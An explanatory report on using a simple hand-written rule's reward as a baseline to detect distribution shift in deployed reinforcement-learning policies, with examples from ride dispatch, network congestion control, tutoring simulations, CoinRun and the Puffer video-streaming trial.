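# Comparing a deployed learned policy with a simple rule to detect distribution shift

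## What is compared, and what counts as a distribution shift?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers use it to control network traffic, pick the quality of streamed video and match drivers with passengers. They usually train the program in a simulator or on recorded data, then deploy the resulting decision procedure elsewhere. If the new environment differs from the old one, the procedure can do worse than it did in training, and its operators may not notice, because a bad week can also happen by chance.

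One way to check for distribution shift is to compare the rewards that the learned policy and a simple hand-written rule collect on the same task. If the policy beat the rule by a steady margin in training and that margin shrinks or grows after deployment, one possible explanation is that the environment has changed. The strength of that inference depends on what the two rewards measure and what counts as a change in the environment.

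### A dispatch service

Imagine a company that sends drivers to people who request rides in one city. Every few seconds, its software decides which free driver goes to which waiting rider. The terms for such problems are standard, and the definitions here follow *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning.

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment: where every car is, who is waiting, how fast each street is moving, which driver is about to go home. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the software, perhaps car positions a few seconds old and the list of open requests. An *action* is a decision, here the assignment of a driver to a rider, or a choice to hold the request a little longer. A *policy* is whatever procedure turns observations into actions. After each action comes a *reward*, a number that scores the result; let it be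 the fare minus a charge for every minute the rider waited. An *episode* is one complete run, say from four in the afternoon to midnight, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in that run:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

(Many researchers discount later rewards. For a single evening the plain sum will do.)

The company's *learned policy* is a neural network that its engineers trained in a simulator of the city and then left fixed. The *simple rule* is "send the nearest free driver". On new evenings in the training simulator, the learned policy earns an average of 100 per episode and the rule earns 80. These numbers are invented, and the margin is generous. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports a gain of a little over 1.3 per cent in total driver income from a learned dispatcher at the ride-hailing company DiDi.

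The nearest-driver rule is a sensible starting point because a short pickup pleases the rider and frees the driver sooner. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023), which describes how the American company Lyft rebuilt its matching system, gives an example where the rule does badly. Driver A is three minutes from Rider 1 and Driver B is two minutes away, so the rule sends B. A minute later Rider 2 appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. The two pickups now take 12 minutes in total, where the opposite assignment would have taken 8. A policy that anticipates requests can avoid some of this extra pickup time. Lyft's policy keeps learning after deployment, but the learned policy in this report's example is fixed, so that retraining cannot be the reason if its return changes.

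### The gap and the gap change

Returns vary from evening to evening, so the quantity to compare is the average over all the evenings that an environment could produce. Write J(policy; environment) for this expected return. The *gap* in any environment is then

gap = J(learned policy; environment) − J(simple rule; environment)

The *reference gap* is the gap in the training environment, before deployment: 100 − 80 = 20. The *live gap* is the gap in deployment. And the *gap change* is

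gap change = live gap − reference gap

Suppose that in deployment the learned policy earns 82 and the rule earns 76. The live gap is 6 and the gap change is −14. The learned policy is still ahead, so a company that checked only which policy earned more would find nothing wrong. The gap change also equals the rule's drop of 4 minus the learned policy's drop of 18.

The reference gap has to be measured on evenings drawn from the training environment but not used in training. A network trained repeatedly on the same two hundred recorded evenings may have learned chance events in them, such as a stadium concert that let out early. Its performance on those evenings would then look too good, and the gap would shrink on new evenings of the same kind even if nothing in the city had changed.

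Researchers in computer networking have made this kind of comparison before. *GENET* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) defines a "gap-to-baseline" as how far a learned policy falls behind a hand-written one in a given environment, which is the gap with its sign reversed. It uses this measure to find environments where the learned policy trails badly, then trains the policy more on those. The paper's motivating experiments also show a gap changing sign. A learned policy for congestion control (deciding how fast a computer should send data into a network) did well against BBR, a hand-written method, in synthetic networks like those it had trained on. It did much worse than BBR on recordings of real cellular and wired connections.

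In the same experiments, the learned policies beat the rules on average on test networks drawn from the training range, but lost to them in a substantial fraction of cases. So a gap of 20 is an average over a mix of evenings when the policy wins and evenings when it loses, and a change in that mix can change the gap even if no evening is of a new kind.

The gap change is a difference-in-differences, a standard statistical method that compares the before-and-after change in one group with the change in another. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein et al., 2024) recommends this method for tests in which the experimenter introduces the disturbance. Its comparison group is the same agent, run in a simulator with the same random seeds but without the disturbance, so the subtraction gives the full loss in performance that the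 disturbance causes. This comparison isn't possible in a real city, where a Friday evening with roadworks can't be rerun without them. Both dispatch policies operate in the changed city, so the gap change leaves out any loss they share.

### Five components of one step

In machine learning generally, a distribution shift is a difference between the data at training time and at test time. Fujimoto and colleagues use that definition, with falling returns as a possible effect. It is somewhat hard to apply to sequential decisions, because the policy helps to produce its own data. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* by asking what generates each part of a single step of the interaction.

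In one step the world is in state s, the software receives observation o, the policy picks action a, the world moves to a new state s', and a reward r arrives. The chain rule of probability splits the joint distribution of all five, with the bar meaning "given":

p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s'|s,o,a) p(r|s,o,a,s')

Two of these terms simplify. How long a car takes to reach a rider depends on where the car really is and where the software sent it. A stale position on a screen affects the trip only through the assignment. So o drops out of the term for the next state, and by the same reasoning out of the term for the reward:

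p(s, o, a, s', r) = p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s'|s,a) p(r|s,a,s')

From here on, a distribution shift means a change in at least one of the mechanisms behind these five factors. In the dispatch service, they look like this.

The **initial state distribution, p(s)**, describes how many drivers are on the road, and where, when the episode starts at four o'clock. It shifts if, for example, a rival hires away half the drivers who live near the airport. It doesn't cover later states. The state at nine in the evening results from the step before it, so an unusual distribution of cars at that hour is a consequence of something else.

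**Observations, p(o|s).** A phone update makes car positions arrive thirty seconds late. The update doesn't change where the cars are, but the software now works from older positions.

The **policy implementation, p(a|s,o),** can change while the trained parameters stay the same, because the hardware or software that runs the policy changes. For example, the company might move its network to cheaper chips with lower-precision arithmetic, which could change which of two drivers with almost equal scores ranks first.

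**Transition dynamics, p(s'|s,a),** change when, for example, a bridge closes and the same assignment across the river takes twenty minutes instead of eight. A change in the pattern of new requests also counts, because new requests are part of how one state turns into the next. The same is true when drivers start to decline offers, because the action is the assignment as the policy issued it. Wibowo and colleagues similarly treat noise added to an action after the policy has chosen it as a change in transitions.

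**Reward mechanism, p(r|s,a,s').** The company doubles the charge for waiting. An identical trip after an identical wait now scores less.

Differences in how a policy is implemented have caused trouble in practice. The clearest evidence comes from language models, which write text by repeatedly choosing the next word or word fragment. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the software that generates text with the software that trains the model, using identical parameters and input. In one sentence, after "The problem states", the generating software continued with "that", while the training software ranked a colon and a line break first. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such disagreements to differences in low-level code, the order of additions and numerical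 precision.

This problem also occurs in live services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes infrastructure faults that made the company's Claude models give some users worse answers in August and early September 2025. In one case, rewriting the code that picks the next word exposed a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable word.

Of the five components, p(a|s,o) is the only one that the learned policy and the rule do not share. Running the neural network on new chips does not affect the rule, but a closed bridge changes the city for both policies.

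Which component a change belongs to depends partly on how one describes the state. Rain is part of the opening if it sets in before four o'clock and part of the transitions if it starts at seven. For robots that work from camera images, Wibowo and colleagues similarly count a repainted background as a change in the initial state, moving light as a change in the transitions, and a repositioned camera as a change in observations. An experimenter can change one mechanism at a time, at least in a simulation. Wibowo and colleagues did so in a 30-by-30 grid where an agent has to reach a target without hitting any of ten obstacles.

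| Component | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Agent starts on the bottom side | Agent starts on the right side |
| Observations | Local view in its true position | Local view shifted by one cell along both axes |
| Policy implementation | Actions chosen from exact scores | Actions chosen from rounded scores |
| Transition dynamics | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
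| Reward mechanism | −0.0001 per move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1 per move, −1 for an obstacle, +1 for the target |

### A shift and its consequences

The definition concerns mechanisms, so it excludes many changes in the data that look like shifts. Suppose the company retrains its policy one night, and the new version sends many more cars to the airport. Long queues of free cars at the terminal, once rare, now form every hour. The states are new and the returns are different, but no component has changed, so Wibowo and colleagues would not call this a shift. In work on learning from fixed datasets, however, "distribution shift" often means this mismatch between the states in the data and the states that a new policy reaches. That usage is reasonable for a different problem, thin data coverage.

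Change over time is also not a distribution shift unless the rule that produces it changes. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. Each step looks different from the last, but there is no shift until someone replaces the rule. By that standard, the evening rush is not a shift if the training simulator included the same rush.

Performance also does not show whether a shift has occurred. In the grid experiment, PPO, one of the learning methods, succeeded in 73 per cent of episodes just before its view shifted and 76 per cent afterwards. It was still learning, and its improvement outweighed the harm from the shift, although it would have done even better without the shift. Wibowo and colleagues offer a procedure for dating a suspected shift from a fall in performance, but they warn that the fall does not establish that a shift occurred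 or which component shifted.

A shift can even leave the observations looking the same as before. In another of their examples, an agent begins 70 per cent of its episodes on the left, and a camera reports its side correctly. Later, only 30 per cent of episodes begin on the left, but the camera now mirrors the scene. The camera therefore shows "left" at the start of 70 per cent of episodes in both periods, though two components have changed. The change can be detected only once the agent starts to move, because its motion appears mirrored.

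### Before deployment or during it

The same component can change at different times, which affects what a company can compare. If the simulator underestimated traffic from the start, the live gap will differ from the reference gap on the first evening, and the company will have no good period of deployment to compare against. If the simulator was accurate and the bridge closes in the sixth week, the live gap starts near 20 and then moves, so the first five weeks can serve as a second reference. Researchers usually call the first situation out-of-distribution deployment and the second non-stationarity, and a service can have both.

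A real shift can involve several changes at different times, as Azagirre and colleagues' account of Lyft during the COVID-19 pandemic shows. Demand fell sharply in early 2020, while many drivers kept working for the first few weeks before supply shrank too. Riders returned over the next two years at different rates in different places, and stimulus payments, new variants and petrol prices caused smaller shocks. For a fixed policy deployed in 2019, all of this would have been a change during deployment, but if the same policy had been trained on 2019 data and first deployed in summer 2020, much of it would have been a mismatch from the first day.

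### What makes a rule simple

A rule is simple if it uses few inputs, has few tuned parameters, and was not fitted to the training environment. "Send the nearest free driver" uses only each driver's pickup time and has no parameters to tune. One of the baselines that Xia and colleagues use is equally simple and sends each request to the server with the least work.

A hand-written rule can still depend on the training environment. The more it does, the less useful it is as a fixed point, and there is no sharp cutoff. Lyft's matching method takes only a few lines to write down. Every few seconds it collects all open requests and free drivers, gives each possible pair a weight, and picks the assignment with the highest total weight. But most of the improvements over the years came from carefully choosing weights and filters, and weights that engineers have tuned for years on one market reflect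 much about that market. Xia and colleagues mention a similar borderline case in video streaming, a system named Oboe, which sets the parameters of a hand-written method from the mean and variance of the network's bandwidth.

Any rule's performance depends on its environment, though, so the simple rule's score of 80 can fall too. When free drivers are scarce, the nearest one may be far away. Long pickups then keep drivers busy for longer, which makes free drivers even scarcer. Economists call this spiral the wild goose chase.

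## Why can a simple rule's reward help reveal a shift?

A simple rule's reward can help reveal a shift because the expected return of a fixed policy can change only if the environment, or the way the policy runs, has changed. The rule's return can fall too, so it is not a constant baseline.

### From a changed return to a changed component

Take one possible evening in the dispatch city and write down every state, observation, assignment and reward from four o'clock to midnight. The probability of that exact evening is the probability of its opening state, multiplied at every step by the probabilities of the observation, the assignment, the next state and the reward. Those factors are the five components. The expected return is an average over all possible evenings:

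J(policy; environment) = Σ P(evening) × R(evening)

The sum can change only if at least one of the five components changes, because otherwise every evening keeps its old probability. The expected gap is the difference between two such sums, so a change in the gap also implies that a component has changed. So does a change in the rule's expected return alone.

The argument holds only if both policies stay fixed and the company calculates reward the same way for both, before and after deployment. If the simulator measured a rider's wait from the request and the live system measures it from when a driver accepts, the returns will differ even if the simulated and real cities are identical. The argument is also about expected returns, which the company can only estimate from averages over a limited number of evenings, and those averages can change by chance.

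A change in the learned policy's expected return is enough to show a shift, even without a rule. But the rule can also reveal shifts that change its own expected return and not the learned policy's. When the learned policy's return does fall, the rule's return gives some idea of whether the city has become harder for any policy. The nearest-driver rule takes only a few lines of code, which an engineer can check by hand. If those lines still run correctly, a change in the rule's expected return must come from one of the four components that both policies share.

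Unchanged returns don't rule out a shift, since a city can change without affecting either one. A live gap also can't reveal a shift without a reference gap to compare it with. If the company first measures the gap in deployment and finds the rule ahead by 10, the learned policy may have been behind all along.

A learned policy can fail to do much better than a simple rule even when there has been no shift. When Xia and colleagues trained policies on a wider range of simulated networks, the policies' average lead over the rules shrank quickly, even on new networks from the same range. They explain that each training update uses only a few dozen randomly chosen networks, so when the range is wide, successive updates can push the policy in different directions. In a large randomized trial on the streaming service Puffer, a learned policy failed to beat a simple rule. This result is a possible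 sign of a shift only because the policy had won in earlier tests.

### Four pairs of returns

Suppose again that the learned policy earned 100 per evening before deployment and the rule earned 80. Here are four invented outcomes.

| Change in the city | Learned policy | Simple rule | Live gap | Gap change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers log off without warning | 66 | 76 | −10 | −30 |
| Many offices close for good | 70 | 52 | 18 | −2 |
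| Drivers become scarce | 100 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| A bridge closes while demand rises | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |

**Drivers log off without warning.** In the simulator, a driver who finished a trip nearly always took another, so the learned policy often held a request for a minute until a nearby car came free. In the live city, many of those drivers go home instead, so the held riders wait for cars that never become available, and the waiting charge grows. The rule loses only 4 because it never holds a request. The gap between the two policies shows this shift clearly, and it is the pattern people usually have in mind when they propose the comparison.

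Suppose many offices close for good, leaving fewer evening commuters. The learned policy's return falls by 30 and the rule's by 28, so the gap between them barely changes. A company that tracked only the gap would probably notice nothing in a few weeks of noisy data, even though its returns had fallen by about a third.

When drivers become scarce, the rule sends cars on ever longer pickups, while the learned policy already holds such requests until a car is closer. The rule's return falls and the gap between the two returns doubles. Someone looking at a dashboard could mistake this for an improvement in the learned policy, whose return hasn't changed. An alarm that goes off only when the gap shrinks would miss the shift. The company may also care about the drop in the rule's return if it plans to switch to the rule in an emergency.

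In the last row, both policies lose money because of the closed bridge and gain the same amount from the extra requests, so their average returns don't change. The averages would also stay the same if a street that neither policy uses closed, or if good evenings got better and bad ones got worse by equal amounts. A monitor based on average returns can't detect these changes.

The company should track both returns as well as the gap, because a gap of 18 could come from returns of 70 and 52 or from returns of 98 and 80, under very different city conditions.

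### Difference-in-differences and the blame for a loss

Detecting a shift is easier than explaining why the learned policy lost money. Difference-in-differences reasoning can divide the loss between causes, but it needs an extra assumption. In the row with 66 and 76, it would attribute 4 points of the learned policy's loss to the city becoming harder, because the rule lost 4, and the other 30 to the policy not suiting the new city.

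The assumption is easiest to see in the method's most famous application, a study by David Card and Alan Krueger that *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) summarises. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Card and Krueger measured the change in fast-food employment from February to November of that year in both New Jersey and Pennsylvania. If employment in the two states would otherwise have moved in parallel, Pennsylvania's change shows what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise. Subtracting Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's leaves the effect of the wage law.

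*Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) writes this *parallel-trends assumption* as

E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰ | A) = E(Y₁⁰ − Y₀⁰)

Here A marks the group, and Y₀⁰ and Y₁⁰ are the outcomes before and after, without the treatment. In words, the average change without treatment is the same in both groups. Nobody can check this directly, because we can't observe what would have happened in New Jersey in November 1992 without the wage rise.

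In *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025), the control group's change represents every influence except the treatment. Pennsylvania had no wage rise, but in the dispatch case the nearest-driver rule has to work in the changed city. The treatment therefore has to be something like the learned policy's extra dependence on the old city, rather than the shift itself. The assumption is then that, without this dependence, the learned policy would have lost exactly as much reward as the rule.

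The assumption that the two policies' returns move in parallel can easily be false. Suppose demand falls by 30 per cent and both policies lose 30 per cent of their return. The learned policy drops from 100 to 70 and the rule from 80 to 56. The gap shrinks from 20 to 14, so simple subtraction would attribute a 6-point loss to the learned policy, even though it still earns 1.25 times as much as the rule, as before. The returns moved in parallel if the change is measured in percentages, but not if it is measured in points.

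Or suppose requests and drivers become so unpredictable that planning ahead helps very little, and the best possible dispatcher for the new city would earn 80. The learned policy's return of 66 is still poor, but at least 20 of the 34 points it lost were unavoidable. The rule's reward could not reveal this because the rule never planned ahead. In both examples, the gap change correctly shows that the city changed but misstates how much of the loss is the learned policy's fault.

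Fujimoto and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using matched simulator runs. The undisturbed copy of the agent does what the disturbed copy would have done without the disturbance, so the trends are parallel by construction. The two copies also have identical returns before the disturbance, so the "before" terms cancel and the estimate is just the difference in returns afterwards.

In one test, five trained agents managed a simulated power system together, and the experimenters replaced some of them partway through. Swapping in one or two agents that had trained with a different group made little difference, but swapping in three caused a steep fall. A single untrained replacement caused an even larger fall. Because of the matched copies, the replacements alone caused these falls.

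A different method is used for disturbances the experimenter can't control, as is usually the case in deployment. It forecasts each agent's returns from its recent ones, with a 99 per cent prediction interval, and compares the forecasts.

### Evidence from computer networks

Xia and colleagues justify GENET, their method of picking training environments by the size of the gap, partly by claiming that rules are "less susceptible to any discrepancies between training and test environments" than learned policies. This claim is important for monitoring, and their congestion-control experiments fit it. In the earlier comparison, a policy trained on synthetic networks beat BBR on similar networks (the reference gap) and lost to it on recorded ones (the live gap). They also trained a policy on recordings of cellular connections and tested it on recordings of wired ones, then did the reverse. The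 learned policy trailed BBR both times, so the unrealistic synthetic networks were not the only problem. Still, these experiments cover only two trace collections and one rule, and a change in the gap between the policy and BBR doesn't show that BBR's own return held steady.

A learned policy may earn a poor return because the environment is hard or because the policy still has room to improve there, and a simple rule's reward can help distinguish the two. In one video-streaming example, a partly trained policy and a rule earned about the same on one set of bandwidth recordings, while the rule earned more on a second set. Further training on the first set improved the policy marginally on that set and made it worse on the second. Training on the second set improved the policy on both.

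If a short hand-written rule gets a reward of 76 in the new city, then 76 is attainable there, and a learned policy getting 66 could improve by at least 10 points. If both do badly, the city may just be difficult. Across 73 random congestion-control configurations, a larger shortfall relative to the rule tended to go with a larger improvement after training.

The congestion-control policy that Xia and colleagues trained makes one decision per interval, and each interval has to be long enough to collect a batch of acknowledgements. Rules such as BBR can adjust after every acknowledgement. When bandwidth suddenly collapses, the learned policy reacts late, and more training may not help much because it makes decisions too infrequently.

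Xia and colleagues also ran their improved policies and the rules back to back on five real internet paths, at least five times each. On one path, the bandwidth was always far above what the best video quality needed, so the rules just picked the best quality and the learned policy had almost no room to do better. The gap between a learned policy and a rule can therefore shrink because the task has become easy. On another path, the learned congestion-control policy did worse than the rules, which Xia and colleagues attribute to a deeper queue of waiting packets than any in training. This looks like a real mismatch in transition dynamics, though a handful of runs is weak evidence.

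### Are rules really more stable?

*Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests the claim about rules more cleanly. It describes a simulated course in which a tutoring program decides when to tutor a student, quiz them or try to raise their motivation. The program's reward combines the student's grade, a bonus for passing and the student's remaining free time. The learned policy is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Under the rule, the program tutors the student until its estimate of their mastery passes a limit such as 85 per cent, and quizzes them when that estimate is too uncertain.

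Both started from a typical class. The experimenters then changed the mix of strong students, who nearly always pass without help, and weak students, who hardly ever do.

| Class | Learned policy | Simple rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, as in training | 1.0644 | 1.0585 | 0.0059 |
| Half strong, half weak | 0.8988 | 1.0113 | −0.1125 |
| One quarter strong, three quarters weak | 0.8039 | 0.9995 | −0.1956 |

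Between the typical class and the hardest one, the learned policy's reward fell by 0.26 and the rule's fell by 0.06, so the gap change is −0.20. The pass rate fell from 96.4 to 58.2 per cent under the learned policy, and from 99.6 to 98.6 per cent under the rule. Jiang and colleagues observed in other experiments that the learned policy tends to delay tutoring and collect the reward for free time, whereas the rule tutors early. Delaying does little harm in a class of mostly capable students, but it probably explains much of the drop in a weak one.

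The result supports the idea that rules are steadier, with two reservations. First, the reference gap is only 0.0059, and the researchers picked the best version of the network from an erratic training run, which tends to make such a gap optimistic. That selection probably doesn't explain a drop of almost 40 points in the pass rate, though. Second, the rule relies on a statistical model of student progress that comes from the typical class, so it isn't entirely independent of the training environment.

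The most important reservation is that a learned policy with broad training may not be fragile at all. In the same experiment, a second network, trained on the class that was half strong and half weak, scored 1.0278 on the typical class, 1.0196 on its own training class and 1.0101 on the hardest. Its scores stayed within 0.02 of each other, so it was steadier than the rule, which lost 0.06. The original network was apparently fragile because its training class was narrow.

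Rules also have weak points. Cubic, a widely used hand-written method for congestion control, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. That is usually right on a wired network, but wireless links also lose packets at random because of interference, and slowing down doesn't help with those losses.

On a link with no random loss, *BBR Fairness Evaluation Using NS-3* (2024) found Cubic slightly faster than BBR, at 9.31 against 9.12 megabits per second. But in *Statistical Learning Based Congestion Control for Real-time Video Communication* (2019), random loss of only 0.5 per cent pushed Cubic below half of the link's capacity, while BBR and the paper's own learning-based method continued to perform well. According to *BBR* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, Cubic can sustain at most 3 megabits per second when 1 per cent of packets are lost and a round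 trip takes 100 milliseconds, however fast the link is.

In *LearningCC* (2020), connections using Cubic filled 27 per cent of the link at 3.5 per cent random loss, while the paper's own learning method stayed above 90 per cent even at 5 per cent loss. That method keeps learning as it runs, so this isn't exactly a comparison of two fixed policies, but it clearly shows that loss can hurt a rule more than a learned policy. If a company used Cubic as its rule and its customers moved from wired to wireless connections, the gap between the two would widen. The learned policy could then lose much of its return and still seem to do well by comparison, because Cubic had lost more.

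### Choosing a rule

The case of Cubic suggests choosing a rule whose assumptions will still hold under the changes that are likely in deployment. For a network with wireless customers, BBR is a better baseline than Cubic because random loss affects it much less. However, in the 2019 experiments, BBR ignored random loss on a satellite link but still left capacity unused because its sending rate swung widely. For the dispatch company, the nearest-driver rule is a reasonable baseline as long as drivers don't become scarce.

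The rule also has to be reasonably good. Xia and colleagues tried two absurd baselines, one that chose the highest video quality whenever playback had stalled and one that sent each request to the busiest server. The learned policy quickly beat them everywhere, so the gap no longer indicated where it needed more training. Similarly, a dispatch rule that earned close to zero in every city would have a stable return but be useless for monitoring, because the gap would be roughly the learned policy's own return and wouldn't correct for changes in difficulty that affect both policies. A good rule earns less when the task gets harder for any policy, but relies on few of the things that the learned policy came to rely on in training.

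No single rule is likely to be good in every respect, and Xia and colleagues suggest comparing the learned policy with whichever rule in a set does best. For monitoring, separate comparisons with each rule may be more informative. If the learned policy's lead over Cubic grows while its reward stays about equal to BBR's, random packet loss is an obvious possible cause. But each extra rule needs its own share of live cases, and some of those customers will get worse service.

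The rule must also be the same procedure in the simulator and in deployment. Xia and colleagues mention that simulators sometimes lack features that a rule needs, even when they have everything the learned policy needs. They considered this a minor problem for choosing training environments, but it could be serious for a reference gap. If the rule does worse in the simulator because it lacks those features, the learned policy's lead looks too large. When the full rule runs in deployment, the gap shrinks, and the company may look for a shift that never happened.

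### Competent behaviour with a low reward

A learned policy can appear to behave sensibly after a shift while earning little reward, so watching its behaviour without checking the rewards can miss the shift. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an example in CoinRun, a simple video game where the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. The experimenters trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. The coin is the only source of reward, so the return was low. Of the five components, only the initial states had changed.

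Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and added a simple rule that alternates at random between moving right and two diagonal moves to the right. Across 50,000 levels with moved coins, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent and the rule in 55.50 per cent. Training added less than four percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues think even this small lead may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent repeatedly jumps against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible behind it.

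Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent's internal state could be used to decide when to ask a supervisor for help. Methods based on the internal state requested help only after the agent had made a mistake. Their analysis suggests that the internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. The reward reveals the failure because it depends on the coin.

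As with the tutoring network, broader training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

Armstrong and colleagues give no score for their rule on the original levels, so there is no reference gap to compare with the 3.63-point lead, and the lead alone can't show a shift. It does show how closely the agent's results match those of a policy that ignores the coin. But "always go right" would be a risky rule for monitoring. Like the agent, it depends on the coin's old position, so both returns would probably fall when the coin moved, and the gap might not change much. A rule that heads for the coin wherever it is would keep more of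 its return, so the gap would reveal the agent's mistake.

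## What have comparisons in real deployments found?

The fullest live comparison of a learned policy with a simple rule comes from Puffer, a free website on which Stanford University researchers stream American television. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomized trial there that included the learned policy Pensieve and the simple rule BBA. Pensieve had beaten BBA in earlier tests. On Puffer, Pensieve's viewers spent slightly less time with the video frozen but saw slightly worse picture quality.

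### Choosing the quality of a video

A streaming service doesn't know in advance how fast a viewer's connection will be, so it cuts each video into short chunks and prepares several compressed versions of each. Puffer's chunks last about two seconds and come in ten versions, from about 200 kilobits per second to about 5,500. Before each chunk is sent, an algorithm picks one version. Engineers call this task *adaptive bitrate selection*, where the bitrate is the amount of data used for each second of video.

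Chunks that have arrived but not yet played wait in a buffer, which on Puffer holds up to 15 seconds of video. If the buffer holds four seconds and the next chunk takes six seconds to arrive, the picture freezes for two seconds, which is called a *stall*. Larger chunks usually look better, but they take longer to arrive, which makes stalls more likely.

BBA uses only the buffer level to limit chunk size and does not predict connection speed. When the buffer is nearly empty, it allows only small chunks, and it raises the maximum size steadily as the buffer fills. Puffer's version then sends the chunk with the best picture quality within that limit.

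Pensieve is a neural network that picks the version directly. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays recorded connection speeds. Its reward rises with bitrate and falls with stalls and jumps in bitrate between chunks. Such a network can learn, for example, that an erratic connection needs a fuller buffer than a steady one, which BBA ignores.

The trial also included three algorithms that plan several chunks ahead. MPC-HM estimates the connection's speed from the last five downloads, then picks the sequence of chunks with the best predicted result. RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious variant. Fugu, which the Puffer researchers designed, plans the same way as MPC-HM but uses a neural network to predict how long each possible chunk would take to arrive.

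### The trial and its result

Puffer assigned each visit to an algorithm at random, and viewers didn't know which one they had. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams from about eight months of 2019, totaling 13.1 years of video. Pensieve and BBA each account for about 125,000 of those streams.

The researchers left out streams that played for less than four seconds, which were more than half of the total. Excluding streams after random assignment can bias a trial if one algorithm drives away more viewers at the start. This probably caused little bias here, because the excluded shares were similar, at 56 per cent for Pensieve and 57 per cent for BBA.

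| Algorithm | Picture quality (dB) | Time stalled (%) | Average minutes on the player | Change in quality between chunks (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 16.26 | 0.17 | 31.6 | 1.05 |
| BBA | 16.56 | 0.19 | 32.1 | 1.11 |
| Fugu | 16.64 | 0.13 | 33.6 | 0.74 |
| RobustMPC-HM | 16.01 | 0.12 | 31.0 | 0.98 |
| MPC-HM | 16.61 | 0.22 | 30.8 | 0.79 |

Picture quality here is SSIM, a measure of how closely the compressed picture matches the original, converted to decibels. Higher is better.

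Pensieve's viewers had about 6 seconds of stalls per hour of video, compared with about 7 for BBA's, but Pensieve's picture quality was 0.30 dB lower.

Pensieve and BBA do not differ much in either time stalled or picture quality. Pensieve's average time stalled is about 11 per cent below BBA's, which chance could easily explain, since the 95 per cent confidence intervals extend between 13 and 21 per cent either side of each algorithm's average. Yan (2020), in *Practical Machine Learning for Sequential Decision Problems on the Internet*, thinks that viewers are unlikely to notice the difference in picture quality between Fugu and RobustMPC-HM in any single chunk, and the difference between BBA and Pensieve is less than half as large.

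To say which policy earned the higher return, someone has to decide how much a stall matters compared with a sharper picture. Fugu and the two MPC algorithms all planned with the same score for each chunk:

score = picture quality − change in quality − 100 × seconds stalled

With the trial's averages, this formula gives about 15.07 for BBA and 14.87 for Pensieve, so the rule was ahead by 0.2. Pensieve would match BBA only if stalls counted roughly six times as much. This is a rough calculation from rounded figures, and Pensieve was not trained to maximize this score. But the two policies were close on any plausible weighting, and Pensieve no longer had a clear lead.

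### What the earlier tests had measured

The original Pensieve study reported improvements of 12 to 25 per cent, based on emulation, in which real streaming software runs over an artificial network, and on short tests over real connections. Subtracting that lead from the Puffer result would not properly measure how the gap changed, because the two studies used different policies and scoring.

Yan and colleagues used Pensieve's published code but trained new networks for live television. They trained for longer and adjusted the setting that controls exploration, as Pensieve's designers advised. They trained six versions, tried them by hand on a few real networks and kept the best. They also removed the code's assumption that a video would end before the viewer left. BBA picked chunks by SSIM on Puffer, whereas the original study based its quality measure on bitrate.

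The Puffer researchers' emulator provides a better reference. They ran Puffer's server and connected ordinary web browsers to it through artificial links whose capacity followed recordings of American home broadband published by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Each browser used a different algorithm and played the same ten-minute clip over more than 15 hours of these recordings.

Pensieve stalled less than any other algorithm in the emulator, but more than Fugu and RobustMPC-HM in the live trial. Yan and colleagues also found that almost every algorithm came close to the best available trade-off between stalls and quality in the emulator, while the live results fit this pattern less closely. Because the same researchers ran the same server software in both settings, these differences are stronger evidence of a mismatch between environments than a comparison with the original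 study would be. The mismatch existed from the first day of live service.

### Possible causes

Yan and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference from the original study.

Pensieve was trained on the FCC recordings and another set from Norway. When plotted, the speeds of real Puffer connections had a markedly different distribution from those in the FCC set. A policy that has rarely met very fast or very slow connections may handle them badly.

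A recording of speeds also leaves out much of what happens on the internet. The emulator gave every connection the same 40-millisecond delay, while real delays vary and other traffic competes for the same links. Download speed also depends on the size of the chunk, partly because congestion control affects small and large downloads differently. But in a simulator that replays recorded speeds, the policy's choice of chunk doesn't affect the speed it gets. This mismatch would be a difference in transition dynamics, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

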